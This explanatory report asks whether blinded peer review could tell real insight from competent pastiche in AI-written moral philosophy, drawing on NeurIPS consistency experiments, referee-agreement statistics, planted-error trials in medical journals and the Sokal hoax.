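# Can peer review vet AI-written moral philosophy?

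## What does peer review do, and what would it be asked to do here?

In peer review, experts in a field judge a piece of research before a journal or conference publishes it. These referees usually work unpaid and anonymously, and they advise an editor, who makes the decision. The practice is newer than its reputation suggests. The philosopher Neil Levy writes in *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review* (2023) that *Science* adopted it around 1940 and *The Lancet* in 1976. Before that, editors relied on their own opinions.

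Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write complete papers in moral philosophy, with a thesis, a survey of the literature, objections and replies. "AI-written" here means that a language model produced most of the text, though how much a human contributed varies from case to case. Somebody has to decide which of these papers are worth reading, let alone agreeing with. Peer review is the obvious way to do this, and a case at the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* has already made its use a practical question. How well it would work depends on what editors and referees do with a paper.

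### A paper goes to a philosophy journal

Ergo's *Peer Review Policy* describes in unusual detail how the philosophy journal handles submissions. The author first removes anything identifying from the paper, including the file's metadata. An area editor who does not know who wrote the paper then reads it. If the editor thinks acceptance is less likely than not, the editor rejects it without consulting anyone, normally within three weeks. About two thirds of Ergo's submissions are rejected at this stage, which is called desk rejection.

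The remaining third go to blinded review, in which the referees know no more about the author than the editor does. Each referee recommends acceptance, minor revisions or rejection, and has to give reasons. The editor normally needs two reports, but may reject the paper if the first to arrive is negative. Ergo's editors are meant to ask for revisions only when they think the revised paper has at least a 90 per cent chance of acceptance. The author then revises the paper, at least one referee reviews it again, and the editor accepts or rejects it.

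The details differ at other journals. At the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS), each chief editor reads every submission. An associate editor may then have to send twenty or more invitations before enough people agree to referee, so in practice the expert referees are whichever experts accept. At *Ethics*, a leading journal of moral philosophy, an editor and then an associate editor consider a paper before any referee sees it (Driver and Rosati 2019, *The Review Process*).

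Philosophy journals can accept very few of the papers they receive. Daily Nous' *Philosophy’s Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025) reported that the *Journal of Philosophy* had received 403 submissions in the first half of 2025 and had so far accepted one. That number is less alarming than it looks, because 108 of those papers were still in progress and the count left out earlier submissions. David Wallace, commenting under the post, pointed to better figures from *Ethics*. By April 2024, the journal had accepted 10 of the 510 papers submitted to it in 2022, or 2 per cent, and only one was still undecided. Most papers sent to a journal never reach experts in their topic. In the *Journal of Philosophy* figures, editors had issued 192 desk rejections, against 63 rejections with comments.

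### A paper goes to a machine-learning conference

Machine-learning researchers compete for places at conferences, which review papers on a set schedule. NeurIPS, one of the largest, accepted 5,290 of the 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025, or 24.52 per cent, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Its organisers have also had two committees judge the same papers, which makes its procedure useful to know.

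The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes the conference's current review process. Authors submit an anonymous paper of at most nine pages, not counting references and appendices. Several referees each write a report, then score the paper from one to four on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and from one to six overall. They also rate their own confidence from one to five. The definition of a 3 on that scale allows a referee to be "fairly confident" without having checked the mathematics carefully.

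An area chair, a researcher in charge of a batch of papers, then reads the reports and the paper and writes a first summary of what would have to change for the paper to be accepted. NeurIPS added this step in 2026 so that authors would know which criticisms mattered (NeurIPS, *Refining the Review Cycle*, 2026). The authors reply to each report in up to 10,000 characters, but they may not submit a revised paper. The referees and area chair discuss the reply with the authors, then among themselves. The area chair writes a verdict and goes through it with a more senior colleague. The 2026 timetable allowed just under four months for all of this.

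A philosophy editor typically works from two prose reports, has a good deal of discretion, and can ask for a rewritten paper, while an area chair has several sets of scores, a written defence and a deadline. Acceptance rates also differ, at roughly one in fifty for *Ethics* and one in four for NeurIPS. Saying that an AI-written paper "passed peer review" therefore conveys little without naming the venue.

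### Filtering, improving, certifying, directing attention

People expect peer review to do several things at once. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, by Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, mentions quality control, protection against error and misconduct, fairness and constructive help, and adds that hiring, promotion and grants depend on the results. Four jobs matter for AI-written philosophy, and peer review can do some of them while failing at others more easily than one might think.

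A journal filters well if the papers it accepts are better on the whole than the ones it rejects, even if a few accepted papers are bad. Certifying is a much stronger promise, because it applies to each paper individually. A reader who finds an argument in *Ethics* assumes that competent people have examined it and found it "reliable enough to be taken seriously", in Levy's phrase.

Whether referees should also improve papers is a matter on which journals openly disagree. Ergo tells its referees that their job is to evaluate submissions, "not improve them". Ethical Theory and Moral Practice, a journal of practical philosophy that rejects over 80 per cent of what it receives, tells its referees that they are examiners but "most importantly" mentors. (It is not obvious who the pupil would be if a language model wrote the paper.)

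Peer review also rations readers' attention. Kenny Easwaran, another commenter at Daily Nous, observed that if readers can cope with 100 papers a year from a journal, that number stays the same whether authors submit 200 or 5,000. The rejection rate therefore has to rise with submissions, even if the papers are as good as ever. A rejection may mean only that the journal was full, and easily produced machine-written submissions would presumably make that more common.

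If we use peer review to decide which AI-written arguments deserve belief, we rely almost entirely on its ability to certify papers. Deciding which arguments are worth reading is a less demanding use. A procedure could be decent at narrowing down thousands of papers and still be poor at certifying any one of them.

### What a philosophy referee can check

A referee can check whether a paper's conclusion follows from its premises, and whether the works it cites exist and support what the author claims. Checking citations matters here because language models sometimes invent references. Originality is harder to check because the literature is large, and a referee can compare the argument only with what they have read or can find.

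The premises are harder to check. A typical premise in moral philosophy is a judgement about a case, for instance that a surgeon may not kill one healthy person to save five others with the organs. No experiment bears on it directly, and no later event will prove it right or wrong, so the referee relies on their own judgement and perhaps their sense of what colleagues would accept. Referees in machine learning are better placed, at least in principle, because authors can submit code and data that a determined referee can run. In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) does not expect referees of theoretical papers to verify every line of a proof, but somebody else can check the proof later. Philosophers who later assess a published argument in ethics still have to rely on their own judgement of its premises.

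This probably affects where referees look. In the same comment thread at Daily Nous, Timothy Scriven doubted that a journal would now accept W. V. Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", a classic of twentieth-century philosophy whose steps many readers find hard to follow. Easwaran replied that he would like to think he would have told Quine to shorten the early sections and keep the striking new picture of knowledge. He conceded, though, that people "find it easier to engage with" arguments. One exchange is weak evidence, but it fits the suspicion that referees press hardest on what they can check most easily.

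### The proposal

The proposal is to treat blinded experts' acceptance of an AI-written moral argument as evidence, though not proof, that the argument contains an insight. Acceptance is evidence as long as referees accept papers with an insight more often than papers without one, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much more often they do.

Peer review is an appealing way to vet AI-written moral philosophy because it already exists, so nobody has to found an institution or settle what moral knowledge is. It draws on people who have spent their careers on the subject. Blinded referees also judge the text rather than its source, because a referee who does not know that a machine wrote a paper cannot dismiss it or be impressed by it for that reason.

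That last attraction is open to dispute, because not everyone wants a text judged apart from its source. The 2026 NeurIPS conference had a separate track for position papers, which its call describes as arguing for a view about what should be done (NeurIPS, 2026). That makes them closer to moral philosophy than most of what the conference publishes. The track's chairs required substantially human writing and then announced that they had desk-rejected 178 submissions, 18.4 per cent of the total, largely on the scores of an AI-text detector. In a post, the chairs argued that authors who submit machine-written text shift the work of verifying it onto referees, and that when the text is good, it is unclear who deserves the credit (NeurIPS, 2026).

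Levy worries instead that blinding removes some relevant information along with the prejudice. He holds that a paper's quality is partly relational, so who wrote it and where it appeared can rationally affect how good a reader takes it to be. Readers may be sensible to use these cues even if the cues don't change the quality itself, so the rule "judge only the text" is contestable.

### Insight and competent pastiche

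In this report, an insight is a new reason, distinction or case that survives close criticism and should change what competent thinkers believe. Competent pastiche has the form of good philosophy, but it gives no new reason or its argument fails on close reading. Suppose, for example, that a doctor has one dose of a drug and two equally ill patients, each of whom will die without it. Must she toss a coin, or may she simply give it to one of them?

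Here is one answer:

> Both patients have an equal claim to the dose, so the doctor must toss a coin. Giving the dose to one without a lottery treats the other's claim as weaker, and so denies him equal respect. The arbitrariness of a coin toss is no objection, because only an arbitrary procedure can honour the equality of their claims.

And here is another:

> Suppose a nurse assigned the two beds by lot last night, and the doctor gives the dose to whoever lies nearer the door. Each patient had an even chance of getting that bed. If fairness required only equal chances, tossing a coin now would add nothing. Anyone who still thinks the doctor should toss one must have another reason, perhaps that both patients can see the choice was not hers.

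The first answer reads well, and it even has an objection and a reply. Its second sentence is the trouble. A shopper who takes one of two identical tins does not rank the other tin lower, and the argument gives no reason to think that a doctor who simply picks is doing anything different. Everything after that sentence depends on it. The second answer separates two things that are easy to run together, having an equal chance and being able to see that one had it. A defender of lotteries now has to say which of them matters. (Treat the point as new for the sake of the example. Philosophers have written a good deal about lotteries, and a real referee would have to find out whether someone got there first.)

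The second answer is also made of familiar ideas. That lotteries can be fair is well known, and lawyers have long said that justice must be seen to be done. These ideas support the answer only in combination. This is the hard middle case, and it would be a mistake to settle it by definition. NeurIPS lets a "novel combination of existing techniques" count towards originality if the authors explain the reasoning behind it, and a similar allowance seems right in philosophy. If so, the fact that a model recombined what it had read is no objection by itself. But pastiche is recombination too, so a referee has to see that one arrangement of familiar ideas yields a reason and the other does not, and surface features will not help. The editors of a philosophy journal hosted at the University of Groningen look first at style, basic argumentative structure, references and engagement with the literature,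 according to its *Review Process* page. Full-length versions of both answers could easily pass that stage.

### Reliability and validity

Suppose a removal firm wants strong workers but has no time to test their strength, so it hires the tallest applicants. Two clerks with tape measures will agree on every applicant's height to within a centimetre, so their measurements are highly reliable. But the method has poor validity as a way of finding strong people, because many tall people are not strong, and hiring a third clerk would not change that.

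In peer review, reliability is the degree to which different referees or committees reach the same verdict on the same paper, and validity is the degree to which their verdicts track the quality they are trying to measure. Referees who all rewarded clean structure and thorough citation would agree with one another, but they would also accept every skilled imitation of good philosophy. Judging human authors by polish may have worked tolerably, since a person who can write a polished philosophy paper has usually spent years thinking about philosophy, but a language model can write one without that experience.

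Poor reliability limits validity. If referees' errors are random, the correlation between one referee's scores and the papers' true quality cannot exceed the square root of the correlation between two referees' scores. For example, if two referees' scores correlate at 0.25, neither referee's scores can correlate with quality at more than 0.5.

Disagreement is not always a sign of bad judgment, however. Levy grants that what gets published is somewhat arbitrary but denies that this shows journals choose badly. Suppose that 60 of the 510 papers sent to *Ethics* were excellent and that the journal had room for 10. Two teams of editors might choose almost entirely different papers, all of them excellent. A journal can work well despite that kind of disagreement, but the proposal about AI-written arguments fails if one team accepts an empty paper that the other would have caught.

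## Would other referees have reached the same decision?

The best evidence on how often two teams of referees disagree comes from NeurIPS, which gave the same papers to two teams working separately in 2014 and 2021. Few conferences or journals do this, because it doubles the work. The papers were about machine learning, so the results bear on moral philosophy only indirectly.

### The 2014 experiment

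In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence look back at an experiment they ran as chairs of the 2014 conference. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. They split the referees between the committees at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both committees had the expertise they needed. Each paper's authors wrote two separate replies, and the paper went into the programme if either committee accepted it.

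The referees did not know which papers were in the experiment. The area chairs did, which is a weakness, though Cortes and Lawrence had asked them to give these papers no special treatment. Four papers dropped out, and the other 166 fared as follows.

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 | 122 |
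| Total | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The committees disagreed about 43 papers, or 25.9 per cent, which was roughly what people had expected. Cortes had predicted 25 per cent and Lawrence 20, and the median guess on a public forecasting site was around 30. People were startled, however, that Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, and that Committee 1 rejected 22 of the 44 that Committee 2 accepted. With a different committee, about half of the papers at the conference would have been different.

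Both figures are correct. The overall rate of disagreement is lower because most submissions to NeurIPS are rejected, and the committees agreed on 101 rejections. But readers of a published paper never see those 101, so the figure of one half is the relevant one for judging whether a second committee would also have accepted the paper.

How bad is one half? If either committee had drawn its acceptances by lottery, it would have rejected about 74 per cent of the other's. The usual way to make this comparison is with kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

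- The committees agreed on 123 of the 166 papers, or 74.1 per cent.
- Committee 1 accepted 25.9 per cent of the papers and Committee 2 accepted 26.5 per cent. Two lotteries with those rates would both accept 6.9 per cent of papers (0.259 × 0.265) and both reject 54.5 per cent (0.741 × 0.735), so they would agree on 61.3 per cent.
- Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could have been: (74.1 − 61.3) / (100 − 61.3) = 0.33.

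Agreement between the committees was therefore about a third of the way from chance to perfect. A paper that one committee had accepted had about a 50 per cent chance of being accepted by the other, compared with about 17.5 per cent for a paper that one had rejected.

These numbers are less exact than they look, since each committee accepted only about 40 papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would repeat between 38 and 64 per cent of acceptances. That range excludes the roughly 25 per cent that a lottery would give, but it's too wide to treat "half" as a precise figure.

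### The repeat in 2021

By 2021 NeurIPS had more than five times as many submissions as in 2014, and many researchers suspected that its decisions had become more random. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how that year's chairs tested the suspicion. They duplicated a random 10 per cent of the 9,122 submissions, recruited two area chairs and twice the usual number of referees for each, and split them at random between the two copies. This time neither committee knew about the experiment, which removed the main weakness of the 2014 design.

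When authors received their first reports, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under review. The two committees disagreed about 203 of these, or 23.0 per cent. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35.1 per cent. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6 per cent of the time. Kappa, calculated from the published table, is 0.35. The result was almost the same as in 2014, with a sample five times as large, so the first result was not due to chance and the conference's growth had not visibly made its decisions less consistent.

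The true rate of disagreement may be somewhat higher. The 882 papers include 118 that authors withdrew after reading their first reports, and these count as agreements although neither committee decided on them. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, leaves them out and gets a disagreement rate of 26.6 per cent. Kappa then falls to 0.31.

Most accepted papers at NeurIPS appear as posters, while a few are also given a full talk (an "oral") or a short one (a "spotlight"). One committee recommended 29 of the duplicated papers for talks and the other recommended 25. Only three papers were on both lists, and random selection would have put about one on both. In their first account of the results, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported that more than half of the spotlights chosen by either committee were rejected by the other. The committees chose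 six papers for orals between them, and in each case the other committee accepted the paper as a poster. Six papers are too few to support a firm conclusion, but there may be a small group of submissions that nearly any committee would accept.

Area chairs had also marked which decisions they would have been willing to change, so Beygelzimer and colleagues could work out what would have happened if the conference had accepted fewer or more papers.

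| Papers counted as accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | Improvement on a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
| Talks and the safer posters | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Actual decisions plus the nearest misses | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

A stricter conference would always repeat a smaller share of its acceptances, because two shorter lists overlap less by chance. The last column corrects for this, and its values still fall as the conference becomes stricter. The committees were fairly good at separating the weakest papers from the rest, but much worse at choosing among the strongest.

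This matters for philosophy because the 2 per cent acceptance rate at *Ethics* is close to the rate in the first row of the table. The comparison does not establish that a second set of referees at *Ethics* would reject nearly nine in ten of the papers it accepted, because NeurIPS chose its talks partly for their interest to a broad audience, and philosophy editors can ask for a rewritten paper before they decide. Still, the result counts against the idea that a journal's acceptances are more trustworthy when it accepts fewer papers.

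Two committees also disagreed in an experiment at ESA, a conference on algorithms. According to *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment* in Communications of the ACM (NIPS is the older name of NeurIPS), nine papers received only top scores from one of the committees. The other committee rejected four of those nine papers and gave all top scores to only two of the nine.

One flaw in the 2021 design may have exaggerated the disagreement. The chairs had asked authors to answer both sets of reports, but some said they would write a detailed reply only for the copy with the better scores. In 50 cases they commented on that copy alone. A committee will be kinder to a paper if it receives a reply to its reports. But NeurIPS accepted only two of those 50 papers, so missing replies can explain very few of the 203 disagreements. Half-hearted replies are harder to count, but they may be why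 committees accepted 22.7 per cent of duplicated papers, against 25.8 per cent of the others.

### Why the committees disagreed

After the 2021 decisions, the chairs showed area chairs and their senior colleagues what the other committee had written about the papers in dispute, and asked which committee had been right. They received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48 per cent of the answers, the respondent called the paper a borderline case on which the committees did not really disagree. In 45 per cent, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7 per cent, the respondent conceded that the other committee had been right.

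Disagreements over borderline papers are the least worrying, because whether such a paper gets in depends on how strict the committee happens to be. If we count a disagreement as harmless whenever an area chair had marked the decision as one that could go the other way, about three in ten disagreements are harmless, and the rate falls from 23.0 to 16.0 per cent.

In other cases, experts really disagreed about how much a contribution was worth or how serious its limitations were. On 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite conclusions.

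Sometimes one committee found a problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or an earlier paper with much the same idea. These cases are the most worrying for anyone hoping to use referees on AI-written philosophy, because competent pastiche may contain arguments that fail on close reading or repeat someone else's. Whether anyone noticed such problems depended on who was asked. The survey does not show how common these cases were. Both committees answered for only 18 papers, and the people who replied may have been more careful than those who didn't.

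### How much of a score is about the paper?

To see how informative a single referee's score is, Cortes and Lawrence modelled every score from 2014 as the sum of three parts: the quality that all referees see in the paper, the referee's general generosity or severity, and the referee's own opinion of that particular paper. They fitted the model to about 6,000 scores and estimated variances of 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for generosity and 1.27 for individual opinion.

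The intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between papers, is 1.28 / (1.28 + 0.24 + 1.27), or 0.46. Correcting for referees' generosity, as the conference did, raises it to 0.50. This is the source of the often repeated claim that half of a referee's score is subjective.

Half may be too high an estimate. Cortes and Lawrence support it by noting that the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55. But each average pooled at least three referees, and averaging cancels out some of the individual opinion. If single scores correlate at *r*, the averages of two groups of *k* referees should correlate at *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.50 and three referees a side, that gives 0.75, well above the observed 0.55. A correlation of 0.55 between the averages implies one of about 0.29 between single referees' scores. Huang does the same calculation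 for 2021 and gets 0.26 or 0.32, depending on whether each committee had four referees or three.

If the model is too optimistic, it is probably because referees on the same committee read one another's reports and discuss the paper, so their scores become more similar. With data from only one committee, a model can't distinguish this effect from a shared perception of quality.

In a preprint, Huang, an independent researcher, used 134,912 public reviews from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, to simulate what two committees would have done with the same papers. The reviews ran from 2017 to 2025, and the simulated committees disagreed about 20 to 25 per cent of the time. Huang then checked the method against the 2021 experiment. With four referees on each committee, it underestimated disagreement, predicting 21.9 per cent when the real figure was 26.6. Allowing for some randomness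 in the area chairs' decisions closed most of the gap. Huang found no solid evidence that decisions had become more random over the nine years. An apparent rise in disagreement mostly disappears when withdrawn papers are included.

Other researchers, using different methods, reach similar figures for single referees. *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review* (2025) gives a correlation between pairs of referees of 0.36 at ICLR in 2023 and only 0.16 at CCN, a conference on computational neuroscience. For journals, the standard reference is *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel (2010). Later writers usually cite it for a mean intraclass correlation of 0.34 and a mean kappa of 0.17. This kappa is unsurprisingly lower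 than the 0.33 from NeurIPS, since it compares individual referees rather than whole committees.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, wanted a human benchmark for automated assessors of research ideas. They compared pairs of papers from 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, in fields from computer science to medicine and the social sciences. When one set of referees scored one paper above another, a second set did the same 61.0 per cent of the time. Chance would give 50 per cent. The result fits the other figures rather well. If scores follow a bell curve and we ignore ties, two sets of scores that correlate at 0.34 will rank a pair of papers the same way 61 per cent of the time.

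Co-authors know their papers far better than referees do, but they don't agree with each other much more often. In a survey that accompanied the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together, and the co-authors disagreed about a third of the time.

Averaging more scores would not fix all this. If single referees correlate at 0.3, then by the formula above, the average of two referees' scores would correlate at 0.46 with the average of another two, and it would take 21 referees a side to reach 0.9. Philosophy journals struggle to find two. Averaging also assumes that a score means the same thing whoever gives it, and *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that. The study looked at 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 and compared papers on different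 topics that had the same average score. Among papers scoring about 5, the five most favoured topics had an average acceptance rate of 52.6 per cent, and the five least favoured 6.6 per cent.

Those are the extremes. In 2026 the median gap between two topics at that score was about 6 percentage points. Area chairs may have known that referees in some areas score harshly and made allowances, so the gap doesn't show that anybody acted unfairly. But if they did make allowances, they needed to know more than the score. A philosophy editor who receives "minor revisions" from a Kant scholar and from a decision theorist presumably has to make the same sort of allowance, with far less data.

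### Scores and later citations

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether the 2014 referees had been right by looking up how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, referees' scores had no detectable relation to citations, with a correlation of 0.05. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, many of which had appeared at other good venues, and found a weak but real correlation of 0.22. They conclude that the referees were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

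I'd expect some of that contrast from the arithmetic alone.

Nearly all the accepted papers had high scores, and scores that vary so little can't predict much. Citations are also a crude measure of merit, especially in philosophy, where a bad argument can attract dozens of replies. Even so, the most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Among accepted papers, the best predictor of citations was the referees' confidence in their own reports, with a correlation of 0.25. Their answers to a separate question about the paper's likely impact had a correlation of 0.16. Cortes and Lawrence guess that clear writing makes referees more confident and also attracts more readers. If they are right, referees respond strongly to clarity, and language models produce plenty of clear writing.

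*Does your paper or the draw of the referee matter more*, a discussion of refereeing in economics and finance, concludes that the paper and the luck of the draw both matter greatly. But it notes that referees may be agreeing about a paper's writing style rather than its quality.

### Grant applications

Studies of research grants have also found that referees often disagree. In *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review*, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon (1981) had new referees assess 150 applications to the National Science Foundation, an American funding agency. About half had originally won funding. The new referees' ratings would have reversed roughly a quarter of the decisions, whereas tossing a coin would have reversed half. The rate of disagreement was about the same at NeurIPS, but the grant referees agreed more relative to chance, because chance alone produces more reversals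 when half of the applications succeed than when fewer do.

For *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research in the United States, with 43 referees and 25 real applications. Two referees' scores for the same application were no closer together than their scores for different applications.

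All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the referees were choosing among good applications. Their disagreement therefore doesn't show that expert review is worthless. It fits the pattern at NeurIPS, where agreement was weakest near the top. The study also suggests that if language models make nearly every philosophy submission competent, referees will spend more of their time on the comparisons they make least consistently.

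### What philosophers know about their own referees

There seems to be no published experiment in which two teams of referees judged the same philosophy papers, and there are hardly any figures on how often two referees of a philosophy paper agree. Editors could count this from their own files. Jonathan Weisberg, a philosopher who has served as Ergo's managing editor, notes in a post summarised at Daily Nous that by the time a paper appears in print, several people at other journals have probably refereed it as well, and nobody else can see what they thought.

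Agreement between referees in a journal's files could be quite different from agreement over all submissions. Ergo's editors can stop at one negative report, so a paper with two reports is more likely to be one that the first referee liked. The reports also wouldn't cover desk rejections, which Ergo's area editors decide and its managing editors approve except in extraordinary cases. The NeurIPS committees reversed half of each other's acceptances even though each had several referees. A desk rejection depends on one person's reading, and nobody seems to know how often a second editor would reverse it.

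The nearest figures come from other fields. Casnici et al. (2016) studied ten years of reports at a journal of social simulation, whose referees come from many disciplines. Referees from the humanities made more generous recommendations than the others, especially than economists and environmental scientists. An author's chances therefore depended partly on the referee's discipline, though the finding is about generosity rather than agreement.

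NeurIPS provides a little evidence about moral judgement, because in 2021 its referees could flag papers for ethical concerns. Among the papers that two committees reviewed, one committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. That isn't encouraging, even though the chairs blamed uncertainty about what referees were supposed to flag, and deciding whether research might do harm is a different task from assessing an argument about harm.

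Philosophers might agree less than machine-learning researchers, since they have no code to run and often dispute one another's premises, or they might agree more because they were trained in the same approach. *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy* argues, partly from the history of the journal *Mind*, that philosophy's referees have long been partisan about which kinds of philosophy to admit. Katzav and Vaesen, whom Daily Nous quotes in *Quality Control, Methodological Bias, and Persistent Disagreement in Philosophy*, accept that mainstream philosophers widely agree about how to do philosophy, but deny that anybody has shown the mainstream approach to be a reliable way of answering philosophical questions. If they are right, two referees could agree about a paper mostly because they share the same training. A high kappa at a philosophy journal would therefore be good news only if we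 had independent reason to trust the shared standard.

### Is disagreement a good thing?

Suppose an editor receives a paper on whether promises made under pressure are binding, and sends it to a specialist on promising and a philosopher of law. The specialist finds the main argument familiar, while the philosopher of law admires its use of a contract case that moral philosophers have overlooked. Their verdicts conflict, but the editor has learned more than she would have from two specialists on promising, so low agreement may just mean that she chose her referees well.

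In a 2025 article, the philosopher Brad Wray argues that critics of peer review have put too much weight on agreement between referees, and that a lack of agreement does not condemn the system (the abstract appears in Aarhus University's *New article by Brad Wray*). That seems right as far as it goes, since we shouldn't want referees to be interchangeable.

But if referees disagree because they give different weight to different merits, as the defence claims, they should agree much better when they score one merit at a time. *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality* tests this and reports agreement of 0.39 for significance and 0.40 for rigour, hardly better than the usual figure for overall verdicts. The rigour figure is the more damaging, because referees can reasonably differ over how much a result matters, but whether an argument holds together isn't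 supposed to depend on taste.

In the same study, 86 per cent of scores were within one point of each other on a six-point scale, so referees rarely disagreed sharply about a paper. But one point decides whether a paper near the threshold is accepted or rejected.

The defence also works better for referees than for committees. An editor can combine reports from the specialist and the philosopher of law and reach a sensible decision. But if varied referees were the whole explanation, two well-mixed committees that each discussed the paper should usually have reached the same decision. At NeurIPS, agreement between committees was only about a third of the way from chance to perfect. Some committees also missed errors that others caught, which is a mistake rather than a different perspective on a paper's merits.

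Lawrence, in *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, also defends disagreement on the ground that "inconsistent errors are better than consistent errors". Every committee will reject some good papers. If all committees make the same mistakes, an unusual paper will be rejected everywhere, but if their mistakes differ, its author can try again. This argument is strong when the authors are humans with unfashionable ideas, and philosophy, with its many journals and history of partisan refereeing, may need such variation more than most fields.

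Unfortunately, people can resubmit empty papers too. Suppose a competent pastiche has a one in ten chance of getting past the referees at any given journal, and the journals decide independently. Its chance of being accepted somewhere within five submissions is 41 per cent. A human author has to wait months for each verdict and may lose heart, but someone with a language model can have a hundred such papers under review at once, and readers will see only the ones that are accepted.

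## Do referees catch faulty papers and keep good ones?

The one-in-ten chance in that example was only an assumption. To measure how often referees pass bad papers, researchers have to know beforehand which papers are bad, and they can't learn that from whether referees agree. They have mostly relied on deliberately adding errors to papers or submitting hoaxes. It is harder to study how often referees reject good papers, because researchers can't add an insight to a paper the way they can add an error.

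### Planted errors

Medical journals have run the most careful tests. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Fiona Godlee and two colleagues put eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, was about to publish, and sent it to 420 referees. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16 per cent found none. Referees who did not know the authors' names found no more weaknesses than the others, but they were less likely to recommend rejection.

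Sara Schroter and colleagues later tested whether training would help. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), they sent 607 *BMJ* referees the same three papers one after another, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Some referees attended a training session, some received a self-teaching package and some had no training. On the first paper, before any training, the referees found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors. On the second and third they found 2.71 and 3.0, and training made little difference. Between 418 and 522 referees reported on each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later review of the evidence against peer review.

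A third test is closer to what a philosophy referee does. In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues wrote a paper reporting a fictitious drug trial, put ten major errors in it, and sent it to 262 referees of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Those who replied missed about two thirds of the major errors, and 68 per cent did not notice that the results failed to support the paper's conclusions. But only about 7 per cent recommended acceptance. A referee who misses most of a paper's flaws can still reject it for a single serious one.

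The averages may understate how many errors referees can catch, because a referee who has found two fatal errors may sensibly stop looking for more, or stop writing them down. But early stopping can't be the whole explanation for the low averages. In Baxt's test, the referees who recommended acceptance had found fewer errors than those who recommended rejection, though they had seen no flaw they considered fatal and so had no such reason to stop early.

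The limited evidence suggests that referees do no better with natural errors than with planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which referees identified only a fifth of the deficiencies in the reporting of real randomised trials.

Suppose a referee has a 30 per cent chance of catching any given serious error. Two referees working independently will both miss it 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). If a paper has nine such errors, they will almost certainly catch at least one, but a moral argument may contain only one. In the answer about the doctor and the coin toss, everything depended on a single sentence, and a referee who read past it would have found the rest in good order. The chance that both referees miss a subtle flaw is probably higher than 49 per cent, because referees tend to overlook the same errors.

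Nobody seems to have run such a trial in philosophy, and the medical figures may not carry over. Philosophy referees might do better, since papers are mostly argument and referees have trained for years to look for bad steps. But they usually find it harder than medical referees do to decide whether something is an error. Everyone in medicine accepts that a trial is faulty if it allocates patients to treatments in a biased way. Every philosophical argument has gaps, as Levy points out, and a referee may treat the same gap as fatal, as fixable in revision, or as something the author was entitled to set aside. He thinks the choice depends heavily on how charitably the referee reads, and that referees read well-written papers more charitably. If so, referees will tend to excuse gaps in a fluent pastiche that they would object to in a clumsier paper.

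### What the hoaxes can show

Hoaxes have had far more publicity than the planted-error trials, though most are weaker evidence. In the most famous, in 1996, the physicist Alan Sokal sent *Social Text*, an American journal of cultural studies, an article arguing that modern physics had done away with the idea of a reality independent of human beings. The journal published it, and Sokal then announced in *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies* that the article was "liberally salted with nonsense". The editors said in a statement carried by Times Higher Education that they regretted publishing it, but they also pointed out that *Social Text* did not use peer review, so the hoax is not evidence about referees.

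Levy even defends the editors, on the grounds that they knew the main ideas, though they couldn't follow the details, and a physics professor was vouching for the physics. Sokal called his own experiment "admittedly uncontrolled" and later claimed only that the editors of one journal had neglected their duty by not consulting anybody who understood quantum physics. Read that way, the episode supports having referees.

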